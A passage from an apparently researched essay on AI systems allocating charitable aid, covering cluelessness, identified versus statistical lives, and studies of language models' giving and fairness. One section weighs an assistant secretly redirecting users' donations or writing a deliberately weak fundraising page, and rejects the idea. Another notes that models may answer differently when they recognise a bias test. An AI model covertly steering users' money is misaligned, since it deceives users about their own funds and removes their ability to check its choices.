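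He can't prove that the range of reasonable beliefs is that wide, and says he relies largely on intuition. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would do better, because there is so little evidence that they work. He doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are right, but knows of no convincing decision theory that supports them.

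He defends maximality on the grounds that it doesn't rank one option above another when the evidence supports no preference. The worst-case rule settles more choices, but only because it requires the allocator to treat the most pessimistic reasonable estimate for each option as if it were true. Under the restrictive rule, no option is permissible, which doesn't help an allocator who has to choose one.

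Greaves adds that maximality doesn't explain why these choices are so uncomfortable, since people don't agonize over two options they know to be equally good. She tentatively prefers the view that when reasonable probabilities lead to different answers, there is no fact about whether an option is permitted. That describes the discomfort better, but the allocator still has to choose.

### Settling on a best guess

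Under the orthodox view of probability, a rational allocator should pick a single value of *p* and act on it. If it picks 0.5, the indirect effects cancel and A is better by 15,400 units. But an allocator that picked 0.4 would fund cash and one that picked 0.45 would fund medicine, and neither could show that the other was unreasonable. Shrinkage doesn't help, because it requires a prior and they disagree about the prior.

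A precise probability protects against one kind of mistake. Mogensen describes a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but if your probability for the claim covers a wide enough range, maximality lets you refuse each one. Nobody with a precise probability would refuse both. This is a weakness of maximality, but you could also secure the $5 by considering the two bets together, without guessing how likely the claim is.

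Many allocators ignore effects they can't foresee. This works for simple cluelessness. In a complex case, ignoring the effects on population gives the same answer as assuming they are worth zero, and the allocator has no better reason to believe that figure than −20,000. Caring less about the distant future doesn't avoid the problem either, since families may start having more or fewer children within a few years.

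### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) tries to justify setting some effects aside. Under this proposal, an allocator should base its decision only on the people for whom it can tell which option is better.

Their example simplifies Mogensen's. Bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor funds the wish, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor funds bednets. When future generations are counted, the wish is worth 6 and the bednets are worth between −60 and 15, so it is unclear which is worth more. When they are left out, the bednets are worth ten times as much as the wish.

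In the bottom-up version of the theory, one of two, the allocator considers each person separately and leaves out everyone whose result is unclear. This can lead it to choose an option that is worse in total whatever happens. Suppose option X is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to either Ben or Cara, while option Y is worth nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would not gain from X. Who would gain from which option depends on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Y's total is always 20 and X's is always 11. But the results for Ben and Cara are both unclear, so the allocator leaves them out and chooses X for Ann's sake.

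Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version, in which the allocator looks for the largest groups whose combined result is clear. Here the group is all three people, so the allocator chooses Y. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the other version because reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. On this view, Ann has a complaint if the allocator chooses Y, and nobody has a clear complaint if it chooses X. But that is hard to accept when everyone knows that Y will give someone a benefit of 20.

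Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, because each comparison may leave out different people. An allocator that followed such a ranking step by step could pay for a series of swaps and end up with a worse option than it started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the allocator plan the whole series in advance and first rule out plans that it should abandon based on a full count of the consequences. They admit that their method may not handle choices about whether to gather more information.

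A more practical problem is that bracketing may not give an answer. Suppose that saving children with malaria medicine leads to more chicken farms and therefore fewer wild animals, and that both chickens and wild animals have bad lives. The medicine may do clear harm if the allocator counts only the children and the chickens, but it does clear good if the allocator counts only the children and the wild animals. If the allocator counts everyone, the result is unclear. Neither smaller group is a better basis for the decision, so bracketing permits either giving the medicine or withholding it. Bracketing clearly favors the medicine only if the allocator is clueless about the animals from the start or doesn't count them.

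It also matters what the allocator brackets. Different people will exist depending on which program it funds, so it is often unclear how to compare the programs' effects on a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest bracketing regions of space and time instead of people. That makes the comparison easier, but regions matter only because of who lives in them.

### Looking for robust options

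Some patterns of action may be good bets even if no single act is. Burch-Brown argued in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that certain patterns tend to have better consequences, for reasons from statistical theory, and that this justifies strategies based on them. But any evidence for such a tendency comes from observed effects, and the dispute is about effects over centuries.

An allocator can sometimes do better by combining options. Suppose that a family planning program, F, does well if a larger population is bad and poorly if it is good. (F's figures are invented, and assume that its value depends only on *p*.)

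| Use of $1 million | Units if *p* is 0.25 | Units if *p* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A: malaria medicine | −24,600 | 85,400 |
| B: cash | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| F: family planning | 40,000 | −20,000 |
| One-third to A, two-thirds to F | 18,500 | 15,100 |

Cash is never the best of the three single programs at these probabilities or any between them, so the liberal rule forbids it. Maximality permits it if the allocator must choose a single program, because neither A nor F beats it at every probability in this range. But the mixture does, so an allocator that can split its money has a clear reason not to put it all into cash, and it doesn't need to decide whether a larger population is good.

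Elliott Thornley won an essay contest on cluelessness in August 2026 with a similar argument, about choosing between acts at random. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the contest drew 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen and two researchers who co-wrote the bracketing paper, said the winning essays hadn't changed their minds significantly. One judge objected that being best on a single reasonable probability is weak support for an option that looks terrible on others. That is a good objection to putting everything into A or F, but it has less force against the mixture, which does reasonably well on all of them.

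However, the mixture is robust only against doubts about population. It could still go wrong if, for example, medicine and family planning both affected the risk of extinction in some unknown way. The evidence on F may also be as inconclusive as GiveWell's studies of contraception.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the all-or-nothing verdict of maximality with degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. For A and B this is 20,400 ÷ 55,000, or 0.37 in favor of A. A score above 1 means the ranges don't overlap. He thinks that doing research and keeping money available for later opportunities might score well.

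This is appealing because a single outlying probability no longer cancels all the others. But the score depends heavily on where the range ends, and one judge pointed out in *Results* that the ends of these ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If the worst reasonable estimate of A's indirect effects were −100,000 instead of −50,000, the midpoint for A would drop to 5,400 and cash would rank higher.

### A reason to doubt maximizing?

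Lenman concluded that if consequentialism can't guide our choices, it isn't an adequate moral theory. One reply is that a theory can be right about what matters even if we can't always tell which act achieves it. Greaves also points out that every plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the problem isn't unique to those who want to maximize the good.

Unforeseeable long-run effects are a bigger problem for people who defend cost-effectiveness as a way to make the world better overall than for people who think a sick child has a claim to help. Someone can act on that claim without knowing what the child's grandchildren will do. An allocator that accepts such claims still has a reason to care about cost-effectiveness, since $1 million spent on cheaper medicine meets more of them. But it gives up the belief that its choice makes the world better overall. It would also need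 to decide how strong the evidence of long-run harm must be before that harm outweighs a claim, so it can't ignore the long run completely.

Cluelessness isn't a good reason to give less. Greaves notes that some people hold back from giving because they aren't confident their donations do good in the long run. But keeping the money has unknown long-run effects too, and the person who keeps it gives up the one benefit they could foresee.

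Greaves also observes that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most of them make a sensible judgment and move on. Perhaps donors should do the same. The comparison makes the uncertainty less troubling, but it isn't evidence that a donor's judgment is more likely to be right than a coin toss.

### Would better prediction help?

Better predictions could settle some of these choices. If research narrowed the range for A's indirect effects to between −10,000 and +20,000 units, A would be ahead by at least 5,400 and the allocator could choose it. But a range from −30,000 to 0, though also much narrower than the original, would leave the choice open because it includes −15,400, the point at which the two programs tie. Research is therefore most useful when it could move the whole range to one side of that point. Studies of how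 families respond when fewer children die might do this if population were the main concern.

Research can also widen the range by revealing effects that nobody had considered. The Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP*, the call for entries to the 2026 contest, summarizes what Anthony DiGiovanni calls the unawareness argument, that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for us to tell which act does more good. A forecaster with a good record on known questions may still have no idea how much probability to leave for possibilities nobody has thought of.

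Some writers hope that the future will become easier to predict after a "lock-in", an event that fixes the course of history for a very long time. Examples would be human extinction and the creation of a benevolent superintelligence that keeps civilization flourishing. Greaves and MacAskill think that $100 spent on reducing the risks of AI saves more than 0.001 lives on average under any probabilities it is reasonable to consider. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They argue that even if we know which lock-ins would be good, we may not know which acts make them more likely. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a weapon.

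Even if an allocator knew that its malaria program would add exactly 100 people to the population, and how each of them would live, it would still have to decide whether adding happy people makes the world better and how to weigh their lives against those of the animals they eat. Better prediction would reduce cluelessness, perhaps enough to settle many choices between aid programs, but it couldn't remove uncertainty about what is good.

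## The person asking for help and people elsewhere

An allocator that counts only the people its aid helps directly may still have to choose between someone it knows about and people nobody can name yet. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones. A miner trapped underground is an identified life, while a child who will survive because of next year's malaria medicine is a statistical one, because nobody can identify that child beforehand, or usually even afterward. Anyone who asks an AI system for help is identified, but most of the people it could help instead are statistical.

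Suppose Mariam is certain to die without an operation and certain to survive with it. An allocator can pay for the operation or, for the same money, vaccinate a million other people, each of whom has a 5-in-a-million risk of dying from the disease the vaccine prevents. Vaccinating them would avert five deaths on average. If the risks are independent, there is a 96 percent chance that at least two of the million would die without the vaccine. Under a cost-effectiveness rule, the allocator should choose the vaccine unless saving Mariam counts for more than saving five other people.

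Governments often favor people they can identify over people they can't. After a mine collapsed in Chile in 2010, the government spent $10 million to $20 million rescuing 33 miners, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 each, though better safety measures would have been more cost-effective. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects arguments about whether this preference is a bias or defensible.

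### Claims before and after the outcome

The main philosophical defense of choosing Mariam comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. When the outcome is uncertain, they disagree about how to measure a complaint. On the ex ante view, an allocator multiplies the harm by its probability, while on the ex post view it looks at what people will actually suffer.

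The table varies the number of people across whom the five deaths are spread. It assumes that when complaints are equally strong, the allocator helps the larger group.

| People sharing the five deaths | Risk to each | Mariam's complaint compared with each of theirs, ex ante | Ex ante choice | Ex post choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Equal | The five | The five |
| 10 | 50% | 2 times as strong | Mariam | The five |
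| 1,000 | 0.5% | 200 times as strong | Mariam | The five |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 200,000 times as strong | Mariam | The five |

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick thinks a government may choose Vaccine 2 because it offers every child better prospects, even though about 1,000 children will die. The ex post view has trouble allowing this, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralyzed leg.

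The philosopher Caspar Hare reaches a similar conclusion by treating a choice for a group as many choices for individuals. If a doctor may give one child the vaccine with the best prospects for that child, she may do the same for each of the million children.

This is a good argument about Vaccine 2, but the ex ante view also implies that the allocator should save Mariam however many people are at risk. If the other vaccine protected a billion people instead of a million, it would avert 5,000 deaths, yet each person's complaint would be just as weak. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that the view gives identified people implausibly high priority, though he also rejects the ex post view. Frick avoids the extreme result by treating individual complaints as only one part of morality, so reasons to save more people can outweigh them. But then his argument supports giving Mariam some extra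 weight and doesn't show that the weight should be more than fivefold.

The ex ante view also gives too much weight to knowing who will die. Suppose a genetic test has identified the five of the million who will die, and the results are in a sealed envelope. On this view, the allocator should save Mariam while the envelope is closed, but if it reads the names, it should save the five instead, because each then has a complaint as strong as hers. It is hard to believe that the right choice depends on whether the allocator has read the names. Suikkanen also objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the view gives moral significance to irrelevant information about identity. He proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

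The envelope example assumes there is a fact about who would die. Hare's chapter in the volume edited by Cohen and colleagues considers cases where there may be no such fact. Small differences in who met whom could have changed who caught the disease, so perhaps nobody can truthfully say that the vaccine saved their life. But if the allocator withholds the vaccine, about five particular people will die, and their deaths will be as bad as Mariam's would have been.

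Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends favoring identified people in another way. Contractualists care about justifying acts to actual people, so a standpoint that we know somebody occupies takes priority over one that may have no occupant. We know that Mariam exists and needs the operation. If the risks to the million are independent, there is a 0.7 percent chance that none of them would die, in which case there would be no victim to whom the allocator owed a justification. That possibility may matter when a program will probably help nobody, but a 0.7 percent chance seems too small to justify letting the other deaths happen.

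### Concentrated risk, relationships and roles

Some philosophers think it is unfair for one person to bear a large risk when many could each bear a tiny one. Mariam faces certain death while everyone else is almost safe, so paying for her operation makes people's prospects more equal. This gives the allocator a reason to help her even if it doesn't know her name, but the reason concerns people's prospects, and in the end the disease will do all of its harm to about five people. An allocator that gave double weight to anyone facing certain death would still choose the vaccine.

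Relationships can be a stronger reason to help particular people first. A surgeon who has begun Mariam's operation can't walk out to vaccinate strangers, and a mining company that sent men underground owes them a rescue. But these duties come from a promise or a job, and they can also be owed to strangers. A vaccination officer has a duty to a million people whose names she doesn't know. The surgeon's duty to finish the operation also leaves the health minister free to decide how much of next year's budget goes to surgery.

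### Repeating the choice

Suppose a city of a million people faces this choice every year for 40 years, with a different resident in Mariam's position each time. The table leaves out births, migration and deaths from other causes.

| Policy | Deaths averted | Deaths allowed | Each resident's risk over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the known person | 40 | 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Always vaccinate | 200 | 40 | 1 in 25,000 |

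Before anyone falls ill, every resident has better prospects if the city always vaccinates. Under the ex ante view, the city should therefore adopt that policy at the start, but it acts wrongly each year when it carries the policy out. Frick answers with a decomposition test, under which a procedure is justified only if each step is justifiable when it is taken. This makes the view consistent, but the city then has to reject a policy that everyone would have chosen.

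Mariam could reply that she never agreed to the policy and needs the operation now. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but the residents who would die without the vaccine never agreed to the other policy either.

The argument from repetition is weaker when the same people don't take turns. If Mariam lives in a different city, she gains nothing from the vaccine policy and had no reason to want it. But a habit of helping whoever asks is also unfair to people who never get to ask. An AI system hears mostly from people who have a phone, a connection and a language it handles well, so a mother in rural Chad whose child needs malaria medicine may never be the known person.

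### How people respond to a named child

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to an unidentified group in similar need. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found this effect even when donors learned nothing about the recipients. People gave more to house a needy family if the charity had already chosen the family than if it would choose one later.

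In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people could donate part of the $5 they had earned by answering a survey. They gave more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. Teaching people about this tendency made them give less to Rokia but no more to the millions.

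Later evidence has been much weaker. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average effect of about 0.10 for a single identified victim, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. An effect of that size means there is about a 53 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who read about the child would give more than one who read the statistics, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

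Even that may be too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations and found no effect. When they corrected the published results for journals' tendency to favor positive findings, the average effect almost disappeared. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists their replication as failed. A separate replication with 1,835 Americans also found that people gave no more to an identified child, whether the child was alone or in a group of eight.

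So nobody should defend favoring Mariam by claiming that experiments show nearly everyone would. But small gifts to a child in a photograph are a poor guide to how people respond to a miner underground. The experiments also can't show whether favoring the miner is right.

### Sixteen language models

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of these experiments on 16 language models from nine companies in March and April 2026. The study includes ten experiments and 51,955 usable answers. In the basic version, the model reads that it has earned $5 and may donate any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5 to Save the Children. It then reads either a description of a child such as Rokia or statistics about hunger in several African countries.

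On average, the models gave $4.06 to the child and $3.79 in response to the statistics, a *d* of 0.22, which is about twice Lee and Feeley's figure for people. Kimi K2.5 favored the child most (*d* = 1.56), while GPT-5.2 gave more in response to the statistics (*d* = −0.85). Two models gave $5 every time. Training a model to follow instructions may strengthen the effect, since LLaMA 3 70B had a *d* of 0.47 before that training and 1.38 after it. Other differences between the two versions could also be responsible.

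Another experiment compared several instructions about how to reason.

| Instruction | Gift to the child | Gift after statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Only the last, utilitarian instruction removed the effect. This is surprising because the step-by-step instruction also told the models to consider how many people they could help and how to use the money most effectively. Raiyan suggests that the models built up emotional justifications one step at a time, but he hasn't checked this against their written reasoning.

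Teaching the models about the effect made it stronger. About 94 percent of answers described it correctly, yet the models gave the child as much as before and gave $0.18 less when shown statistics. Given $5 to divide between Rokia and a general fund for millions of people, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. They gave almost exactly the same amount to eight fully described children as to one. Distance mattered less. They gave an average of $4.08 to a described child in the United States and $3.80 to one in Mali.

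The design leaves considerable doubt about what these gifts measure. The dollars are hypothetical, and a model that keeps $2 has no use for it. In the basic experiment, the story also says that a gift will improve Rokia's life, while the statistics don't show what a gift would achieve. A model could reasonably give Rokia more for that reason alone. In nine of the ten experiments, including the one on reasoning, Raiyan told the models to answer as a person in a study would, so they may have been imitating what they had read about donors.

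The size of the effect also varies with temperature, from 0.24 at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly deterministic, to 0.10 at 0.7, which allows more variety. GPT-5.2 favored the child at the first setting and the statistics at the second, and GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. The average gifts in this breakdown also don't match those in the main results, with the child getting $3.52 to $3.62 instead of $4.06. The study is good evidence that the way someone describes recipients can change a model's answer, but weak evidence about how much money a deployed system would misallocate, or in which direction.

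### What an AI allocator owes the person asking

Suppose an AI system has $25,000 to spend for a donor who wants to save as many children as possible. A father writes that his daughter will die without heart surgery, which would cost all $25,000. Malaria medicine saves one child for every $5,000 spent, so the same money would save five children. The system should buy the medicine, because it has made no promise to the girl and the donor has said what the money is for. It should also tell the father quickly, so that he can ask someone else. If the donor had set up the fund for that hospital's patients, the girl's claim would come first.

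An assistant is in a different position when a user asks for help with a fundraising page for a neighbor who needs a kidney transplant. The user has a relationship with the neighbor and is entitled to act on it. The assistant should write the best honest page it can, even if the donations would do more good elsewhere.

In the third role, an AI system might compare two programs for a health ministry. Dialysis would save 20 of the patients now on a waiting list, while treating high blood pressure would prevent 60 deaths among people nobody can identify. The system should report both numbers and how much risk each person faces. It can add that dialysis is the better choice only if saving a known patient counts for more than three times as much as preventing the death of someone unidentified, but the ministry should choose that weight.

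### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models and is the final authority on both. It covers the main public models, so a specialized grantmaking system might follow different rules. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

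In the January 2026 text, Anthropic also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and thinks Claude's role should put many limits on intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address. By this analogy, Claude may refuse to help with a project that would endanger others, but it may not divert the project's budget to bednets.

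OpenAI published a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organized around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The others are minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects.

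OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* counts against reading "care" as a reason to put a dying child ahead of a user's request. It explains that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It also commits OpenAI to optimizing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

Both companies therefore treat other people mainly as a limit on how a model may serve its user. That fits the weak rule of cost-effectiveness, which allows promises and roles to outweigh a larger benefit. This approach leaves hard cases open. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. The rules also describe intended rather than actual behavior. KIberblick's *OpenAIs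 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Informing a user or redirecting one

The case for redirecting users' money depends on scale. Suppose a million users a year ask an assistant for help with gifts that average $100. If the assistant quietly steered 1 percent of that money to malaria medicine, few of the donors would notice, and the $1 million would avert about 200 deaths.

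But the assistant could do this only by deceiving people about their own money. If they found out, they would have good reason to distrust its honest comparisons too, and those could move far more than 1 percent. The 200 deaths are also an estimate, and users who don't know about the steering can't catch a mistake in it. An assistant could also secretly redirect money without making a false statement, by writing a dull page for the neighbor and a moving one for the malaria charity.

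An assistant may tell users about people elsewhere whom their money could help, but how much it should volunteer depends on the request. If a user asks where $500 would save the most lives, the assistant has to include unidentified recipients elsewhere to answer the question. It would be intrusive to lecture about malaria when a user has already chosen to help a neighbor and only wants help with the fundraising page. An intermediate case is a user who says, "I want to help as many sick children as I can, so I'm giving to this girl's surgery." The plan conflicts with the user's own aim, so the assistant should point this out once before helping.

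The assistant should also describe the options in the same form. A paragraph about one girl's braids and her little brother, next to a line about deaths averted per dollar, isn't a neutral comparison. It can give the expected benefit of each option first, then either tell a true story about each or leave stories out.

The same reasoning applies to the assistant's effort. A user who asks for an hour of wedding planning uses computing power that could go to checking charity research. If the assistant planned carelessly to save computing power, the user would get a worse plan and a child in Chad would almost certainly gain nothing, because the assistant can't send the savings anywhere. The company that runs the assistant can redirect computing power, so it could reserve some for health hotlines in poor countries and tell its customers that it has done so.

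## Testing how language models allocate aid

A funder about to give a model a budget needs to know how the model actually behaves. A good test should answer four questions:

- Which principle do the model's choices fit?
- Does it choose the same way when someone rewords the request?
- Does it respond to traits that shouldn't matter, such as a recipient's name?
- Does it act on the views it states?

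To identify the principle a model follows, a tester needs options that the principles rank differently. In the earlier example, averting a death costs $5,000 in the accessible district, and the tester can vary the cost in the remote one. The table shows where three allocators would send the money.

| Cost per death averted in the remote district | Counts every death equally | Gives remote deaths double weight | Always splits equally |
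|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Remote | Remote | Half each |
| $8,000 | Accessible | Remote | Half each |
| $12,000 | Accessible | Accessible | Half each |

The first two allocators differ only in the $8,000 case. The tester can raise the cost in small steps to find the cost at which the model switches, and use that to work out how much weight it gives to the remote district.

### Where models say they would give

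In an informal test in May 2026, a researcher asked ten configurations of seven models where they would give money if they had some. Five configurations answered on effective altruist principles, and two of those named the movement. Another two cited a framework or organization associated with effective altruism. The other three did neither, but ranked effective global health charities first or second.

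The researcher later warned that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than they had first seemed. When the researcher's mother put the question in her own words to the free versions of three models, only Claude answered on effective altruist principles. Most of the change seemed to come from using a weaker version of ChatGPT, but some came from asking what the model would "do with" the money instead of where it would give it. A reader tried a more personal prompt, from a parent whose son had just been in the hospital and who wanted to do more for others. Gemini's answers contained nothing like effective altruism.

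The same reader suggested that models may be repeating the most common answer in their training text, since few people ask where to give without having a cause in mind, and effective altruists probably wrote much of the text on that question. Another informal exercise, in January 2026, fits this explanation. Three models gave mostly evidence-based answers about the best charities in the world, averaging 4.3 out of 5 on the testers' own scale. They averaged 2.2 on the best nonprofits in Africa, where they tended to list the largest ones, and 1.3 on how to help animals, where they said little about farms.

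### Utilitarian or egalitarian?

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models hand out math problems and factual questions to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and treated getting more tasks as greater welfare. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost, which rose with the length of the answers. Fairness was 1 if every recipient got the same number of tasks and close to 0 if one recipient got them all. The overall score was efficiency multiplied by fairness.

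| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues concluded that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, because the models accepted severe inequality for the sake of efficiency. But no model achieved 60 percent of the efficiency of the simple rule that favored the best performers, and random assignment outscored all but five models overall. The models may have been trying to maximize output and doing it badly. They saw only the three most recent turns, which would make it hard to learn which recipients did best.

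Assigning tasks is also a poor stand-in for giving aid. Money and medicine often do the most good for people who are badly off, but in this benchmark the efficient choice is always a more capable recipient. An allocator that favored more capable recipients here might therefore favor the poor when giving out cash, because it could be choosing the most efficient option in both cases.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions that served different values, and the model had to answer with a single letter. When justice was one of the two values, the models chose it 57 to 70 percent of the time, more often than they chose patient benefit, autonomy or avoiding harm when those were offered. The researchers classified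 most of these choices as equality, so they concluded that models favor equal distribution over patients' needs.

Their definition of equality makes this conclusion doubtful. It concerns whether a treatment costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a finite budget, which is close to a question about opportunity cost. Ord would probably refuse the treatment too, because the money could help many more people elsewhere. A model that refused it for that reason would count as egalitarian in this study, even though the reason is to do the most good.

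Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' choices varied with who was making the decision. Among the GPT models, the odds of favoring the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the researchers compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case, and nearly all the cases involving justice had a committee, so the models may have been responding to something else about those cases. GPT-4.1 also wrote the first drafts of the cases, and no doctors or patients answered the same questions.

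Both studies tested several of the same models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The studies used different tasks, and the researchers' labels make the results look more different than they are.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models to judge their own share of a pirate treasure and compared the answers with those of 150 people. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than the people did, but they gave different reasons when asked whether to swap shares than when asked whether their share was acceptable. Someone judging their own share has a stake in the answer, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would divide aid among others.

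### Names and blame

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used a task closer to real aid, in which 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. The applicants' names signaled their race and gender. In the transparent version, the requests differed only in the names. In the disguised version, the applicants' stories also differed, and Lukk balanced names and stories across the whole set to isolate the effect of the names.

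| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |
| Equal splits when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits when gender varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |

One explanation is that the models recognized the transparent version as a test of bias and gave the answer they had learned to give. Lukk also offers the more charitable explanation that an equal split is correct when the requests are identical. But a model that treats race as irrelevant should do so in the disguised version too.

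Some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences add to the average instead of canceling out. Chance can't create a gap when a model splits the money equally, but it can when the model judges different stories and varies its payments for many reasons. Even if the whole $121 gap is real, it is modest, at about 5 percent of the $2,500 average share for four applicants.

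Whether people were to blame for their need mattered far more. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people who had caused their own trouble, for example by quitting a job. Those who had caused their own trouble got $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem, such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatized problem, those who had started to deal with it got $795 more than those who hadn't.

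Cost-effectiveness could justify some preference for a person in treatment if the rent money is more likely to keep that person housed, but it wouldn't by itself justify penalizing someone for a past mistake. Lukk's experiment doesn't show whether the models' choices reflected predicted results or punishment. A tester could find out by stating that the money would help both applicants equally. If the gap remained, it would reflect a judgment about what people deserve, which a funder who wants only need and benefit to count should explicitly rule out.

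Whether a model rates requests or ranks them can reverse the direction of its bias. The models slightly favored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones when they rated one request at a time, but put Asian applicants slightly below white ones when they ranked requests side by side. A charity that used rankings but tested its system only with ratings could therefore miss a bias in the rankings.

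### Exchange rates between lives

If someone asks a model whether all lives are equal, it will probably say yes. Mazeika and colleagues tried to get behind such answers in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by inferring models' values from many small choices. They collected choices between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, from 23 models. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility, *μ*, and some random variation, *σ*:

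probability of choosing A over B = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²))

Φ converts the result into the probability that the model chooses A. That probability is 50 percent if the two utilities are equal and 84 percent if A's utility is higher by the amount in the denominator.

Like GiveWell's moral weights, these utilities imply exchange rates between outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a model that is equally likely to choose to avert one death in Kenya or three in France values the Kenyan life three times as highly. Research using this method found that some models valued people of some nationalities above others, which their developers presumably didn't intend.

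Mazeika and colleagues found that the values were more coherent in more capable models and stayed stable when the questions were translated or rephrased. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also stay stable when the task changes. Five models chose among 50 outcomes, either in reply to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

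The broad ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against human life, the highest rate was about 1.9 times the lowest.

A change that size could redirect a budget. In the earlier comparison between a health program rated 10 and a livelihoods program rated 7, the health program ranks higher only if averting a death is worth more than about 62 doublings of consumption. If a model's implied value were 45 in one context and 85 in another, a ratio of 1.9, it would fund livelihoods in the first and health in the second.

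These figures probably overstate the typical instability, because they compare the two most extreme of five contexts. When Trhlik and colleagues compared contexts two at a time, the typical change was a factor of 1.55. A model writing a Reddit post may also be imitating a Reddit user, without any change in its own values. This distinction hardly matters if an AI is allocating aid, because the context would change where the money goes in either case.

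*EconEvals* (2025) reports much more stable results from a test of patience, which inferred an interest rate from models' choices between sooner and later rewards. Across 36 versions of the prompt, differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in scores, and the wording had no significant effect. But the versions differed only in small details, such as the names of the people involved, so a model might still choose differently if given a different task.

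### From preferences to decisions

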